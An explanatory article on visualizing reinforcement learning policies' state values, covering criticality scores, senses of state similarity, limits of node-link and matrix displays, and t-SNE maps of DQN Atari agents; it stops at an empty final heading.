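# Visualizing an RL policy's expected future rewards across its state space

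## State values and what it means for a policy to treat two states alike

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent is in a state, which is a complete description of its current situation, and it takes an action. The action leads to a new state and earns a reward, a number that may be negative. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and the goal of training is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. Engineers have trained agents to play video games, drive cars, control robots and recommend drug treatments.

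In many of these systems the policy is a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights what the agent will do in a given situation or how much reward will follow. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain this behavior. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions, or the policy as a whole. Visual displays mostly explain the policy as a whole. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, surveyed three reinforcement learning researchers before designing such a display for non-experts. Their first requirement was an overview of the states and their expected future rewards, so that a user could find states where these rewards are very similar or very different.

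That request is hard to meet for two reasons. The state space, the set of all states the agent could be in, may have millions of members, and it is unclear what should count as "similar". The second difficulty appears even in a problem small enough to solve by hand.

### Rewards, returns and values

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines a Markov decision process as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a discount factor γ and a rule for choosing the starting state. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. One can therefore draw the state space as a graph, called the state network, with states as nodes and possible transitions as links.

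The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return of a run is the sum of its discounted rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The state value V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy π. It is an expectation because the environment, the policy or both may involve chance. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a, whatever the policy recommends, and follows the policy from then on. Each can be written in terms of the value of the next state, s′:

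Q(s,a) = Σ T(s′ | s,a) · [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)], summed over all s′

V(s) = Q(s,π(s)), if the policy always picks the same action in s

Suppose an agent can step left or right in a corridor of four cells, s1 to s4. There is a pit to the left of s1 and a goal to the right of s4. Entering the pit gives a reward of −10, entering the goal gives a reward of 10, and either one ends the run. All other steps give no reward. The discount factor is 0.9 and the policy is "go right". From s4 the agent reaches the goal in one step, so V(s4) = 10. From s3 the same reward comes one step later, so V(s3) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Likewise, V(s2) = 8.1 and V(s1) = 7.29.

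| State | V(s) | Q(s, left) | Q(s, right) | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 7.29 | −10 | 7.29 | 8.65 |
| s2 | 8.10 | 6.56 | 8.10 | 0.77 |
| s3 | 9.00 | 7.29 | 9.00 | 0.86 |
| s4 | 10.00 | 8.10 | 10.00 | 0.95 |

States s1 and s2 have similar values but different Q-values for "left". Stepping left is a mistake in both states, but it is fatal only in s1. From s2, it takes the agent to s1, where the policy turns it round, and the detour reduces the return by about 1.5 points.

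### Criticality

The last column of the table puts a number on that difference. Criticality is the best Q-value in a state minus the average Q-value over all its actions:

C(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s,a)

where |A| is the number of actions. In s1 the average of 7.29 and −10 is −1.355, so the criticality is about 8.65; in s2 it is about 0.77. The score measures what the agent would lose, on average, by picking its next action at random. It comes from Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, who call a state critical when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Their example is a self-driving car on a highway. With no other vehicle near, it hardly matters whether the car speeds up or slows down a little; when the car in front brakes hard, only one response will do. They conclude that a user need not know what the agent would do in every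 state, which is also why a designer might use criticality to rank states for inspection.

One weakness of the score is that adding a harmless action can lower it. Suppose the agent in the corridor has a third action, "stay", which earns nothing and leaves it where it is. In s1 this action has a Q-value of 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56, so the average rises to 1.28 and the criticality falls from 8.65 to about 6.01, even though the pit is as close as before. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes a related point with a car on an empty straight road, a state that seems harmless until the possible actions include suddenly steering into a wall. It suggests giving more weight to plausible actions.

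Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, tested the score on robot arms that learn by imitating demonstrations. In a hammering task, the dangerous moment is just before the grasp, when the gripper has to line up with the handle. Best-minus-average missed that moment and peaked later, while the robot was in contact with objects. Their own measure is the most the outcome could worsen if a small error crept into the demonstrated action. When they used it to decide which moments the robot should practise most, success averaged 61.5% over four simulated tasks, against 46.0% with best-minus-average and 48.5% with no weighting. The nearest equivalent in the corridor is the best Q-value minus the worst, which is 17.29 in s1 and 1.54 in s2. Adding "stay" changes neither value. Best-minus-average is still usable for a small, fixed list of actions, but its values are hard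 to interpret without knowing which actions are on the list.

### Five senses of "alike"

We can add a second corridor below the first and reverse it, so that the goal is at the left end and the pit at the right. Its cells are m1 to m4, counting from the pit, so m1 is the rightmost. The policy goes left in all of them, and their values are again 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. So s1 and m1 have equal value and equal criticality, but an agent that took its s1 action in m1 would walk into the pit. In *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Castro (2019) constructs a similar pair of states, which have the same best achievable value but different optimal actions.

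The question "Does the policy treat s1 and m1 alike?" could mean at least five things, and three pairs of cells are enough to distinguish them.

| Sense of "alike" | s1 and s2 | s1 and m1 | s1 and m4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar features (corridor, column) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same action | Yes | No | No |
| Similar value | Roughly | Exactly | No |
| Close in the network's internal representation | Depends on training | Depends on training | Depends on training |
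| Same future behaviour | No | Yes | No |

Features are the variables that describe a state, here the corridor and the column. Similarity of features is the easiest kind to compute and is independent of the policy, but it depends on which variables the designer chose. If the designer had recorded "steps to the pit" instead of the column, s1 and m1 would have looked the same. Castro notes that there is no canonical way to define a problem's states. For example, copying a grid and letting the agent jump at random between the original and the copy doubles the number of states without changing anything that matters for planning.

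Grouping states by whether the policy takes the same action in them is very coarse. It puts all four cells of the upper corridor together, including the one beside the pit. Grouping states by similar value is closest to the requested overview of expected rewards, and it ignores which action earns the reward.

A neural network's internal representation of a state is the activity of its hidden units, a long list of numbers that it computes before producing an action or a value. Two states are close in this representation when their lists are close. The network often computes the value as a weighted sum of the list, in which case states with nearly identical lists must receive nearly identical predicted values. States with very different lists can also receive the same value, because different lists can have the same weighted sum. We therefore can't calculate where a network would place s1 from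 the corridor's values alone; we would have to train the network and inspect its hidden units.

Having the same future behaviour is the strictest sense of "alike" that still refers to the policy. Castro's definition, a version of bisimulation, requires that two states yield the same expected reward at the next step under the policy and lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities. From both s1 and m1, for example, the agent earns nothing for three moves and 10 on the fourth. Castro proves that a distance built on this idea is never smaller than the difference in value, so states with the same future always have the same value. The converse does not hold, because a state that gives a reward of 8.1 immediately and ends the run has the same value as s2, where the agent has to take three steps to earn 10.

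Theorists have ranked several such criteria by strictness. In the ranking Abel reviews, the strictest rule groups two states only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to the same groups of states. Looser rules require equal Q-values for every action, or the same best action and equal value, and the loosest requires only the same best action. Any grouping that meets a stricter rule also meets the looser ones. States s1 and m1 fail every rule because their best actions differ, but they pass Castro's test, which ignores action names. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) likewise ranks distance measures between states from coarse to fine.

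None of these senses is mathematically the right one, so the designer of a display has to choose. A flat picture has few ways to show information: position, colour, links and the shape of a mark. Suppose a designer positions states by their features and colours them by value. A viewer who assumes that the agent does the same thing in nearby states will be right about s1 and s2 but wrong about s1 and m4.

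### True and estimated values

The corridor's values are exact because its rules are known and it has few states. In a large problem, nobody can calculate V(s) for every state, so a network learns to predict it. This prediction is called the estimated value, and it can differ from the true value.

A direct way to check a state's estimated value is to start the agent there, run the policy to the end many times, add up the discounted rewards in each run, and average these returns. Checking a Q-value works the same way, except that the first action is forced before the policy takes over. In the corridor one run is enough, because nothing is random. If the floor were slippery, some runs from s1 would end in the pit and others at the goal, and only the average would approach V(s1). The procedure takes a lot of computation. For its reference values, *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization*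 (2025) used 2,048 runs for each of 256 state-action pairs, more than half a million runs in total.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, applied the check to a language model learning to solve mathematics problems. A state there is the problem plus the text written so far, and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so a state's value is the probability that the model will finish correctly. They took 64 answers, chose 19 points within each, and had the model continue 128 to 256 times from each point. Even 256 continuations leave a margin of error of about 0.06 either way when the true probability is one half. The averaged values often jumped between neighbouring points, while the network's estimates stayed comparatively flat and in some cases moved in the opposite direction.

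Part of the cause, on their analysis, lies in the training signal. The network receives the same target, the final outcome R, at every one of the T positions in an answer. If v₁ to v_T are its predictions and v̄ is their mean, the average squared error splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The second part is the variance of the predictions, so training that reduces the error also pushes the predictions within an answer towards one another. Neighbouring states add to the effect because they share almost all their text, have similar internal representations and move the network's weights in similar directions. When Li and colleagues trained the value network on only a few widely spaced positions per answer, its error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at three points along the answers. Flattening is a problem for anyone who colours states by estimated value, because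 it gives similar colours to states whose values differ.

Estimates can also be consistently too high. Many algorithms train Q-values towards a target that includes the largest estimated Q-value in the next state. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) explains that this inflates the estimates because the average of the maximum of noisy numbers exceeds the maximum of their averages. If two actions are both truly worth 5, and each estimate is independently one point too high or too low with equal chance, the larger estimate is 6 three times out of four and 4 otherwise, for an average of 5.5.

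A policy can still perform well when its value estimates are too high. *A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning* (2026) counted how often estimates exceeded averaged returns in simulated walking tasks. In the humanoid task, a rival algorithm that overestimated more often also earned the higher return. An error that is the same for all actions in a state doesn't change their order. It also cancels out of the criticality score, which is the best Q-value minus the average, but it remains in V(s). If the size of the error varies from state to state, a map coloured by value will show false differences between states, even though the agent's choices and the criticality scores are unaffected.

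### The grid coloured by value

The simplest display of state values is a heat map. If two numbers describe a state, such as the agent's position on a floor, the map is a grid with one cell per state, coloured by V(s). *Topological Visualization Method for Understanding the Landscape of Value Functions* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that learns to climb a virtual volcano. The colours grow warmer towards the summit. Since the agent generally moves to states of higher value, a viewer can trace its likely route by stepping from each cell to a warmer one.

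Two such grids side by side make estimation errors visible. Li and colleagues did this for FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which the agent has to cross a slippery grid without falling into holes. They coloured one grid by true value and the other by the network's estimate. As they enlarged the maze and kept the training settings fixed, the estimated grid became smoother and matched the true one less well.

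Even at its best, the heat map shows little beyond position and value. On a colour scale from −10 to 10, s1 and s2 differ by only 4% of the range, so s1, the cell beside the pit, looks almost as safe as its neighbour s2. Arrows showing the chosen actions would distinguish the upper corridor from the lower, but they would not mark the danger in s1. Distance on the map can also mislead. Nakamura and Shibuya point out that the agent may be unable to move between neighbouring cells, for instance because of a wall, and may be able to jump between distant ones.

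The number of state variables is the main limit on showing values in a grid. Adding a third variable, such as the agent's speed, requires either a solid block, whose outer cells hide the inner ones, or a separate grid for each speed. Six variables with ten values each would take 10,000 grids of 100 cells. When the state is a video-game screen with thousands of pixels, no two pixels would make useful axes.

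## How large a network of states people can read

A node-link diagram, which draws the state network as dots and lines, needs no axes, so a state can have any number of variables. A program can build the network by starting from an initial state, trying every action, adding each new state it reaches, and repeating this from those states until it finds no new ones. A layout algorithm then chooses the positions. The usual kind is force-directed, which treats the links as springs that pull connected dots together while all dots push each other away. States a few steps apart tend to end up close together, and states separated by a wall have no line directly between them because only real transitions are drawn. Colour can show each state's value.

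*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) shows such a drawing for a simplified version of the fruit-picking dice game Orchard, with only two kinds of fruit. For larger models, the same software lets the user explore the network piece by piece by clicking from a state to its successors.

### How fast the number of states grows

Every feature added to a state multiplies the number of states by the number of values the feature can take. In Taxi, a standard test problem, a taxi moves on a 5 × 5 grid with four marked stops. It has to collect a passenger at one stop and drop them at another. A state records the taxi's position (25 cells), the passenger's position (one of the four stops or inside the taxi, so 5 possibilities) and the destination (4 stops):

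25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states

A fuel gauge with ten levels would raise the number of states from 500 to 5,000. A second passenger with their own destination would multiply the original 500 by 20, giving 10,000. Enlarging the grid has a smaller effect if there are still only four stops, because it only adds taxi positions. If passengers can wait in any cell and travel to any cell, a grid with side n has n² × (n² + 1) × n² states, which grows roughly as n⁶.

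| Grid | States with four stops | States with stops anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 500 | 16,250 |
| 10 × 10 | 2,000 | 1,010,000 |
| 20 × 20 | 8,000 | 64,160,000 |

A 1920 × 1080 screen has about two million pixels, so a million states would get two pixels each, with no room for lines.

The basic Taxi problem is easier to draw than its raw count of 500 states makes it look. The destination never changes during a run, so the network splits into four unconnected pieces, one per destination. Some states also never occur, because the run ends as soon as the passenger arrives. That leaves 101 states per destination: 25 taxi positions for each of the three stops where the passenger may be waiting, 25 with the passenger on board, and one final state. With the usual walls, these 101 states have 140 links, not counting actions that change nothing. A good layout would show four small grids for each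 destination, with a single link from each "waiting" grid to the "on board" grid, and someone who knows the game could probably make sense of it.

Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, which allows 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², arrangements. Only about one in a hundred is legal, which leaves around 10¹⁷⁰. No computer could list them all, so a picture of a Go-playing policy has to start from a sample of positions.

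### Where path-finding breaks down

*Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues, 2020) measured how large a node-link diagram can get before people fail to read it. The 22 participants, all with a background in computer science, looked at 42 computer-generated networks with 25 to 175 nodes and two, four or six links per node. For each network, they had to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes on opposite sides of the drawing and report how many nodes lay along it, or answer "unsure". The correct number was always between one and six. Participants could not move nodes or highlight a node's neighbours.

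After each network, participants rated its difficulty on a nine-step scale. The researchers also recorded accuracy, response time, pupil size, heart rate and the brain's electrical activity, which they measured with a 32-electrode cap (electroencephalography, or EEG).

| Links per node | Size from which most answers were wrong or "unsure" | Links at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 nodes | 200 |
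| 4 | 75 nodes | 300 |
| 6 | 50 nodes | 300 |

With six links per node and 75 or more nodes, participants answered about one question in six correctly, the rate expected from guessing. The researchers combined accuracy, time and rated difficulty into one score of how hard each network was. The number of nodes and the number of links each accounted on its own for about 70% of the variation in this score. The length and straightness of the correct path were poor predictors. Yoghourdjian and colleagues think participants examined many other paths before settling on one, so clutter anywhere in the drawing slowed them down.

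The researchers sorted the networks into five groups from easy to hard. As difficulty increased, pupil size first rose and then fell, as did EEG theta activity (brain waves of roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second that tend to strengthen with mental effort) at most of the relevant electrodes. The researchers suggest that people gave up. The analysis excluded "unsure" answers, so some participants had apparently stopped trying and answered anyway. This explanation is a conjecture, since the EEG data were noisy and covered only the last five seconds before each answer. If it is right, designers can't assume that a viewer who gives a quick, definite answer has understood the display.

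These limits may be too strict for some state networks. The test networks had a few hubs with very many links, whereas a Taxi state has at most six actions and most of its links lead to neighbouring cells, so a Taxi network should have fewer crossings. *A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2* (2026), which describes tools for checking the behaviour of software and other systems, reports that a force-directed viewer can show about 1,000 states well if they have a clear structure. That figure is a judgement from practice, and it concerns the quality of the drawing more than what people can find in it.

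### The sizes that experiments had tested

Mishra and colleagues, who designed PolicyExplainer as a display for non-experts, cited a different source for the difficulty of large state networks, *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues, 2018). This survey by an overlapping team covers 152 experiments in which people read node-link diagrams.

Eighty percent of the experiments used networks of 100 nodes or fewer. The most common sizes were 20, 50 and 100, which suggests that experimenters picked round numbers. Thirty-three studies included networks of more than 200 nodes, but in 23 of these the participants saw only part of the network at a time. Few experimenters tried to find the limit. Those who asked participants to read networks in detail mostly stayed below 200 nodes. The survey's authors attributed this threshold to expert intuition and wanted someone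 to test it.

The survey is therefore weak evidence that people cannot read a large state network, because it mainly shows that few researchers had tested whether they can. The 2020 experiment is much better evidence, at least for finding paths. Research on three-dimensional and virtual-reality displays has a similar gap. *Visual Network Analysis in Immersive Environments* (2025) found that only one of 59 papers with user studies investigated how large a network can get before people can no longer analyse it.

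### From finding paths to comparing values

Path-finding is a harder task than following a policy on a display. When the policy is fixed and nothing in the environment is random, each state has only one outgoing link, for the action the agent will take, so a viewer can follow the agent's path without weighing alternatives. The network then has at most one link per node, half the lowest density that Yoghourdjian and colleagues tested in 2020. Randomness adds some links because one action can then lead to several states.

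A viewer looking for states of similar value compares the colours of dots and can mostly ignore the lines. No experiment described here tested this exact task, but several tested tasks closer to it than path-finding is.

Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations*, gave 150 online participants overview tasks on networks of 500 nodes, without colour or interaction. Those who saw node-link diagrams picked the network with more links 88% of the time, and their accuracy in counting clusters averaged 0.81 out of 1. They did worse at matching a network to one of four types, with 54% correct where guessing would give 25%. The researchers used networks of only 50 nodes for a question about a single node's links, because they had found the task unrealistic at 500 nodes without interaction. So people can see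 some of a network's overall structure even when it is five or more times the size at which path-finding fails. Network size may also have little effect on how well people judge the quality of a layout. In *The Perception of Stress in Graph Drawings* (2024), trained novices judged how well drawings reflected the distances in a network, and larger networks did not make this harder, although the largest had only 50 nodes.

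Even with colour, larger networks take longer to read. In a pilot test for *Node, Node-Link, and Node-Link-Group Diagrams* (2014), six people counted the members of a group or searched for a particular node. They took 7.3 seconds with 50 nodes and 40.2 seconds with 350. The time grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes, which is slow, but performance declined far less than it does in path-finding.

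Showing values takes a continuous colour scale rather than the handful of distinct colours that groups need, and similar shades are harder to tell apart on small dots. In *Ten Years Later*, Hye, McNutt and Isaacs (2026) measured this effect by asking 144 people whether two dots in a scatterplot had the same colour. On dots about six pixels wide, the colours had to differ by 8.5 points of lightness, on a scale from 0 to 100, before people noticed the difference half the time. On dots eight times as wide, 4.6 points were enough. For differences between blue and yellow, the thresholds were 20.6 on the small dots and 8.0 on the large ones.

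By that measure, a scale from black to white has about 12 distinguishable steps on the small dots and 22 on the large ones. States s1 and s2 in the corridor, which differ by 4% of the value scale, would be 4 points apart in lightness. Viewers would miss that difference more than half the time, even on the large dots. A coloured network can show which regions have high or low values, but it can't reliably show small differences between individual states.

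### Transition matrices

A matrix avoids crossing lines altogether. It has one row and one column per state, and the cell where they meet shows whether, or how often, the agent moves from the row's state to the column's. Weidele, Afzal and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDOViz*, built both kinds of display into a tool that helps data scientists apply reinforcement learning to business problems such as managing stock. They start from a log of the agent's steps. In their example the agent visits states S1, S3, S1, S4, S2, S1 and S3, in that order, which gives this matrix:

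| From / to | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | | | 2 | 1 |
| S2 | 1 | | | |
| S3 | 1 | | | |
| S4 | | 1 | | |

The matrix is compact and makes it easy to compare two agents cell by cell. As Weidele and colleagues note, it loses the order of the steps. For example, the route S1, S4, S2, S1, S3, S1, S3 would produce the same table. The matrix also leaves out the rewards in the log, so it shows where the agent goes but not how much reward to expect there.

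A matrix of all 500 Taxi states is also large, with 250,000 cells. Most are empty, because Taxi has only six actions, none with a random outcome, so each row has at most six filled cells. Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov (2017), in *Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations*, point out that a matrix takes up the same space however few links there are, whereas a layout algorithm can pack a sparse node-link diagram tightly. They compared the two displays with 557 online participants and an interactive network of 258 cooking ingredients. On ten questions about connections, people using node-link diagrams were more accurate on five and less accurate on two. Many matrix users gave up early when they had to find the length of a path. The two displays were about equal on questions about groups, some of which used colour to mark the groups.

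In the 500-node experiment, participants identified the type of network 92% of the time with matrices and 54% of the time with node-link diagrams. Abdelaal and colleagues found no significant difference in counting clusters or comparing the number of links. But they tested networks with up to 32 links per node, and matrices work better for dense networks. For a state network with few links per state, a node-link diagram is usually better for following the agent, while a matrix suits comparisons of overall patterns before and after training.

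AutoDOViz supports that comparison by sorting the states into a chosen number of clusters before it counts the moves. With ten clusters, the example matrices show scattered moves early in training and more selective ones later. Weidele and colleagues write that the node-link graph could in principle handle thousands of states, limited mainly by the time needed to compute the layout. The path-finding results suggest that people would have trouble reading it at far smaller sizes. In their test with 13 data scientists, 12 answered every question about the matrix correctly, and 12 did so for the graph. The questions covered the number of clusters, the change in behaviour after training and the agent's route. The researchers reported no comparison between network sizes, so the test does not show how many states people can read.

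### Ways to shrink the picture

When a state network is too large to read, a designer can sample, rank, merge, project or filter. Sampling keeps only some of the states, such as those the agent visits in a few hundred runs, and may miss rare but dangerous ones. Ranking orders the states by a score such as criticality and shows the top of the list. Merging replaces a group of similar states with a single node. The history of mCRL2 describes a version that removes transitions back to earlier states and groups the states into a tree, which can show the structure of up to a million states. Projection usually drops the links and draws each state as a dot near others with similar descriptions or internal representations, so thousands of states fit on one screen.

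Filtering hides every state that fails a condition. In PMC-VIS, a browser-based tool for exploring state spaces, the user selects ranges of values on a chart of the states' properties. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) gives an example in which the user keeps only states where a variable x is 0 and the state's responsibility score for an outcome is at least 0.2. Filtering would also work with state values or criticality, provided the user already knows which range to look at. AutoDOViz lets users filter the states and then cluster those that remain.

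## Maps of a game-playing network's states, coloured by value

A projection can show a video game's states on a flat map without axes or links. A program records the network's internal representation of each state the agent visits, places states with similar representations close together, and colours each state's dot by the state's estimated value.

Researchers developed these maps for the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari 2600 video games. The DQN takes the last few screens as input and estimates a Q-value for each action, and the agent chooses the action with the highest value. The network's creators published a map of this kind in 2015. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, turned such maps into a method for studying what an agent has learned. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) expanded the paper under the same title and added an automatic way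 to summarise the map.

### From game screens to a list of 50 numbers

Zahavy and colleagues trained a DQN on each of three games, Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. For each of 120,000 states that the trained network visited in each game, they recorded the screen, the Q-values, the action, the reward and the activations of the 512 units in the network's last hidden layer. The network computes its Q-values from these 512 activations alone.

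Lists of 512 numbers are slow to compare, so the researchers first shortened each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA). Each original list gives a state's position in a space with 512 dimensions. PCA finds the straight line along which the states are most spread out, then the line at right angles to it along which the remaining spread is largest, and so on. A state's positions along the first 50 lines are its 50 new numbers.

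Keeping only the first two lines would give a flat map, but van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) explain in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* why such maps are often poor. PCA is linear, meaning each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, and linear methods mainly keep dissimilar points far apart. If the data lie on a curved surface, keeping very similar points together usually matters more, and a linear method typically can't do that. Zahavy and colleagues therefore used t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) for the last step, from 50 numbers to two.

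### How t-SNE chooses positions

t-SNE first converts the distances between states into probabilities. Suppose we draw a neighbour for state i at random, favouring states that are close to it. The probability of drawing state j is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), summed over all k ≠ i

where xᵢ is the list of numbers for state i and ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the distance between two lists. The width σᵢ controls how fast the probability falls with distance. The user sets it indirectly by choosing a "perplexity", which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each state. The program then finds a width for every state that gives this number, so the widths are small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones. Typical perplexities are 5 to 50. Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, used 30 for the same three games,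 so each state's position depended mostly on its similarity to about one in 4,000 of the others.

Combining the two directions gives one similarity for each pair of states, where n is the number of states:

pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n

The similarity of two dots on the map, at positions yᵢ and yⱼ, has a different formula:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹, summed over all pairs k ≠ l

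The formulas differ because a flat map has too little room. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a flat map only three can. If both formulas had the same shape, points at a moderate distance would crowd together in the middle of the map and close the gaps between clusters. The second formula falls more slowly with distance, which lets these points spread out. Ignoring the denominators, at a similarity of 0.5 the distance is 0.83 under exp(−d²) and 1 under 1/(1 + d²), so close pairs stay close. At a similarity of 0.01 the distances are 2.1 and 9.9, so less similar pairs move almost five times as far apart.

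t-SNE then looks for the positions that make the two sets of similarities match as well as possible. Its measure of mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match:

C = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The program places the dots at random, then moves them in small steps that reduce C. As in a force-directed layout, each pair of dots behaves as if joined by a spring, which pulls them together when they are too far apart for their similarity and pushes them apart when they are too close. Baram and colleagues ran 3,000 steps. Because 120,000 states form about seven billion pairs, both Baram and colleagues and Zahavy and colleagues used Barnes-Hut, a faster approximation of the method.

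Because pᵢⱼ multiplies each term, t-SNE's penalty is large for placing similar states far apart but small for placing dissimilar states close together. Two neighbouring dots may therefore represent quite different states, and later proofs show that t-SNE can mislead in more serious ways.

The last step is to colour the dots, with red for high estimated values and blue for low ones. Large patches of a single colour are weak evidence that the network has learned how the game works, because the dots' positions and colours come from the same 512 numbers. The interesting findings are about which states share a patch. To investigate this, the user can click on a dot to see the game screen, step forwards and backwards through the run, or recolour the map by features of the game, such as the number of lives left.

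### What the maps showed in three games

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and scores by destroying them. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall. The ball can then bounce above the bricks, where it destroys many of them without risk of falling past the paddle. Zahavy and colleagues found three clusters in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left, which differed in the ball's position and direction. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until it finished the tunnel. The estimated value rose as fewer bricks remained in the way and was highest when the tunnel opened.

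Another high-value cluster came from a bug in the emulator, the program that imitates the console. The bug sometimes let the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues saw this cluster as a sign that the network represents the game's dynamics as well as its pixels. The high value supports their reading, since it suggests the network had learned what follows once the ball is above the wall. The fact that these states form a separate cluster is weaker support, because a ball above an unbroken wall also looks unusual.

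Recolouring the map by time revealed that when only a few bricks remained, the agent kept returning to the same states while the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting anything. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the estimated value, showed that the estimates depended partly on the score display. After the player clears the first wall in Breakout, an identical one appears and only the score is different, so the network may treat a familiar situation as a new one. The best networks of the time scored around 450 points, about one wall's worth, out of a possible 896.

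In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and collects divers while the oxygen runs down. Surfacing with a diver on board refills the oxygen; otherwise, the player loses a life. Bringing up six divers earns a large bonus. The agent scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. On its map, states with a diver on board were separate from states without one, but their colours were similar. The estimated value varied with the oxygen level and the number of enemies, but did not rise when a diver was on board or within reach.

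The difference in position makes sense because the agent has to detect whether surfacing is safe. The similar colours have two possible explanations. The agent never collected more than two divers and so never earned the bonus, which means a diver may have added little to the return under its policy. But a diver also lets the agent refuel and go on shooting, which should increase the return, so the estimates may have been too low. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the estimates with averaged returns.

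In Pacman, ordinary bricks are worth 1 point, bonus bricks 5, and a box that occasionally appears 100. The states in which the box was visible formed their own cluster, with lower estimated values. Zahavy and colleagues attribute this to reward clipping. To make training stable across games with different scoring systems, the DQN's training procedure clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so the box counts for no more than an ordinary brick. The estimates are too low as predictions of the game score, but they may be accurate predictions of the clipped return, which the network learned to predict. A viewer of such a map needs to know which reward the colours refer to.

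The maps also revealed a problem with each game's initial states, which landed in isolated spots and had wrong estimated values. The DQN's input covers several screens, but no earlier screens exist when a game starts, so the program fills the gap with blank ones. Zahavy and colleagues suggest repeating the first screen instead. They found no such problem with the final states, which all landed in one region and have a target value of zero in training.

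### Turning the map into a graph

Baram and colleagues say that reading a map this way is tedious and takes experience. Someone also has to program the features for each game. Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Visualizing Dynamics*, automated part of the work by grouping the dots into clusters, each representing an abstract state, and drawing arrows for the agent's moves between them. Baram and colleagues developed this into the Semi Aggregated Markov Decision Process (Semi Aggregated MDP). "Aggregated" means that states are merged, and "semi" comes from the semi-Markov decision process, in which one action can last for several steps.

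The program describes each state by three numbers, its two map coordinates and its estimated value, and groups the states with a version of K-means. Ordinary K-means starts with a set of cluster centres, assigns each state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its states, and repeats this until the clusters stop changing. It ignores the order of the states, so the agent may seem to jump back and forth between clusters. The modified version assigns the state at time t to the cluster whose centre μ has the smallest total squared distance to that state and its neighbours in time:

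Σ ‖xₛ − μ‖², summed over s = t − w, …, t + w

With w = 2, for example, the window covers five consecutive states. If one of them is slightly closer to another cluster but the other four are not, it usually stays in their cluster. A larger window keeps the agent in each cluster for longer but spreads the clusters out more.

Baram and colleagues tried 15 to 25 clusters and window sizes from 1 to 7. They found larger models too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simple. A 25-node graph also has far fewer nodes than the 50 to 100 at which participants in the path-finding experiment began to fail.

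An arrow from one abstract state to another stands for a skill, which is whatever the agent does between entering the first and reaching the second. From the recorded runs, the program estimates how many steps each skill takes on average, how much discounted reward it earns, and how often the agent uses it. The graph does not show which actions make up a skill. It also leaves out visits of fewer than two steps and arrows with a probability below 0.1. These omissions make the graph easier to read, but if the agent moves from one cluster to a "game over" cluster one time in twenty, the viewer will not see that arrow.

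Ben Zrihem and colleagues tried force-directed layouts but found the graph clearer with each node at the average position of its dots on the t-SNE map. Each node shows the average of its screens. In Breakout, a cluster with one main exit had a clear average image of the agent digging the left tunnel. Clusters with many exits had confusing average images, which suggests that they mixed several situations.

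Whether the clusters correspond to skills depends on the representation. Zahavy and colleagues show this with a small maze in which the agent fetches a ball and brings it back. The outward and return routes overlap, so clusters based on location mix the two. When they mirrored the coordinates of the return route, the routes separated and the clusters matched the skills. In the Atari games, they made no such correction by hand and relied on the DQN to have learned a suitable representation.

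### Does the graph fit the agent?

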